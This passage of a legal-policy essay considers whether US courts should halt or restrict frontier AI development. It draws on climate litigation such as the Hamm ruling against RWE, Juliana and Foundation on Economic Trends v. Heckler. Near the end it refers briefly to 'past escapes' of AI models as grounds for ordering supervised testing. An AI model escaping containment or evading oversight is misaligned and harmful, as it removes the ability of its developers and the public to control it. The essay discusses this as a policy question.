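The comparison is weaker than it looks because the figures come from very different methods. The experts in Hamm studied one lake, the slopes above it and one house, whereas Hubinger and Amodei gave personal judgements about a whole field, including systems that nobody has built. Lliuya's own expert argued that thawing permafrost would weaken the rock and put the risk at 10% or even 20% (Baker McKenzie, *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies*, 2025), but the judges preferred the lower estimate from the experts they had appointed. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would likewise need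 good support for an estimate, however high it was.

In another respect, the comparison understates the case against the developers, because the judges in Hamm were considering shallow water in one house. The Constitutional Court's principle suggests that a German judge should accept a much smaller probability when the harm is the death of everyone. The Hamm ruling therefore does not set 1% as the minimum probability for existential danger.

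### The case for judicial restraint

OpenAI argued in Hunt's case that his complaints were policy issues, which a court could not resolve without "subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests" (MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025)). The judge did not need to rule on this argument, but it is the most serious objection to what the nonprofits want. A judge hears the evidence the two sides choose to present and has no staff to test AI models. Legislators can consult many more people, fund a specialist agency and change the rules when the technology changes.

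Federal courts have been strict about this in climate cases. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit accepted that climate change was injuring 21 young people but held that a judge could not order and supervise a national plan to phase out fossil fuels. In June 2026 the same court rejected another youth climate suit, partly because it again found the remedy beyond its constitutional powers (Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026)).

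California courts apply a similar doctrine to the Unfair Competition Law. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a state appeals court held that judges may decline to apply the statute when a case would draw them into complex economic policy. The developers will almost certainly cite that decision. They can add that the legislature chose transparency rules in 2025 instead of a halt, and that Congress is considering several bills.

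An order against a whole industry would also affect people who have no say in the case, such as patients waiting for a drug that a better model might help discover. After the Hamm ruling, RWE warned in *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) that holding companies liable for global climate change would have "unforeseeable consequences" for German industry. RWE had an obvious interest in saying so, but a judge would reasonably hesitate to make such a far-reaching decision on the evidence from one trial.

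Foreign competitors make the decision harder. Halting five American companies could give researchers valuable time if developers in China are years behind, but if they are close behind, it might mostly change who builds a dangerous system first. A judge could hear evidence about how close those developers are but, unlike a president, could not negotiate with the Chinese government.

### The case for acting early

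Weil's point that nobody could sue after an extinction answers these objections. Wrongly allowing a project is also a worse mistake than wrongly stopping one, because nobody can reverse an extinction, while an appeals court can restart a stopped project with only the benefits from the intervening period lost.

The plaintiffs can also argue that a judge who enforces the Unfair Competition Law is not taking over the legislature's job, because California's legislators chose to let private plaintiffs seek injunctions under a broad statute, even against practices that have not yet begun. Waiting for more specific laws also has risks, since Congress has so far stopped short of regulating AI. That may change now that Democrats have won control, according to the Associated Press's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

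These are good reasons for a judge to hear the case, but they do not establish which order to make. The objections about expertise and separation of powers apply most strongly to an indefinite halt to a whole industry, and much less to an order for secure or supervised testing, which a judge could base on past escapes without estimating the probability of extinction. States are particularly well placed to ask for such an order because they do not have to show a loss of their own.

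*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) is a useful precedent for a limited order. University of California scientists wanted to spray genetically engineered bacteria on a potato field to protect the plants from frost. It would have been one of the first releases of such organisms into the open, and nobody could confidently predict their effects. A federal appeals court upheld an order stopping the experiment until the government had properly assessed its environmental risks, but it struck down the part of the trial judge's order that barred the government from approving any other experiments of this kind.
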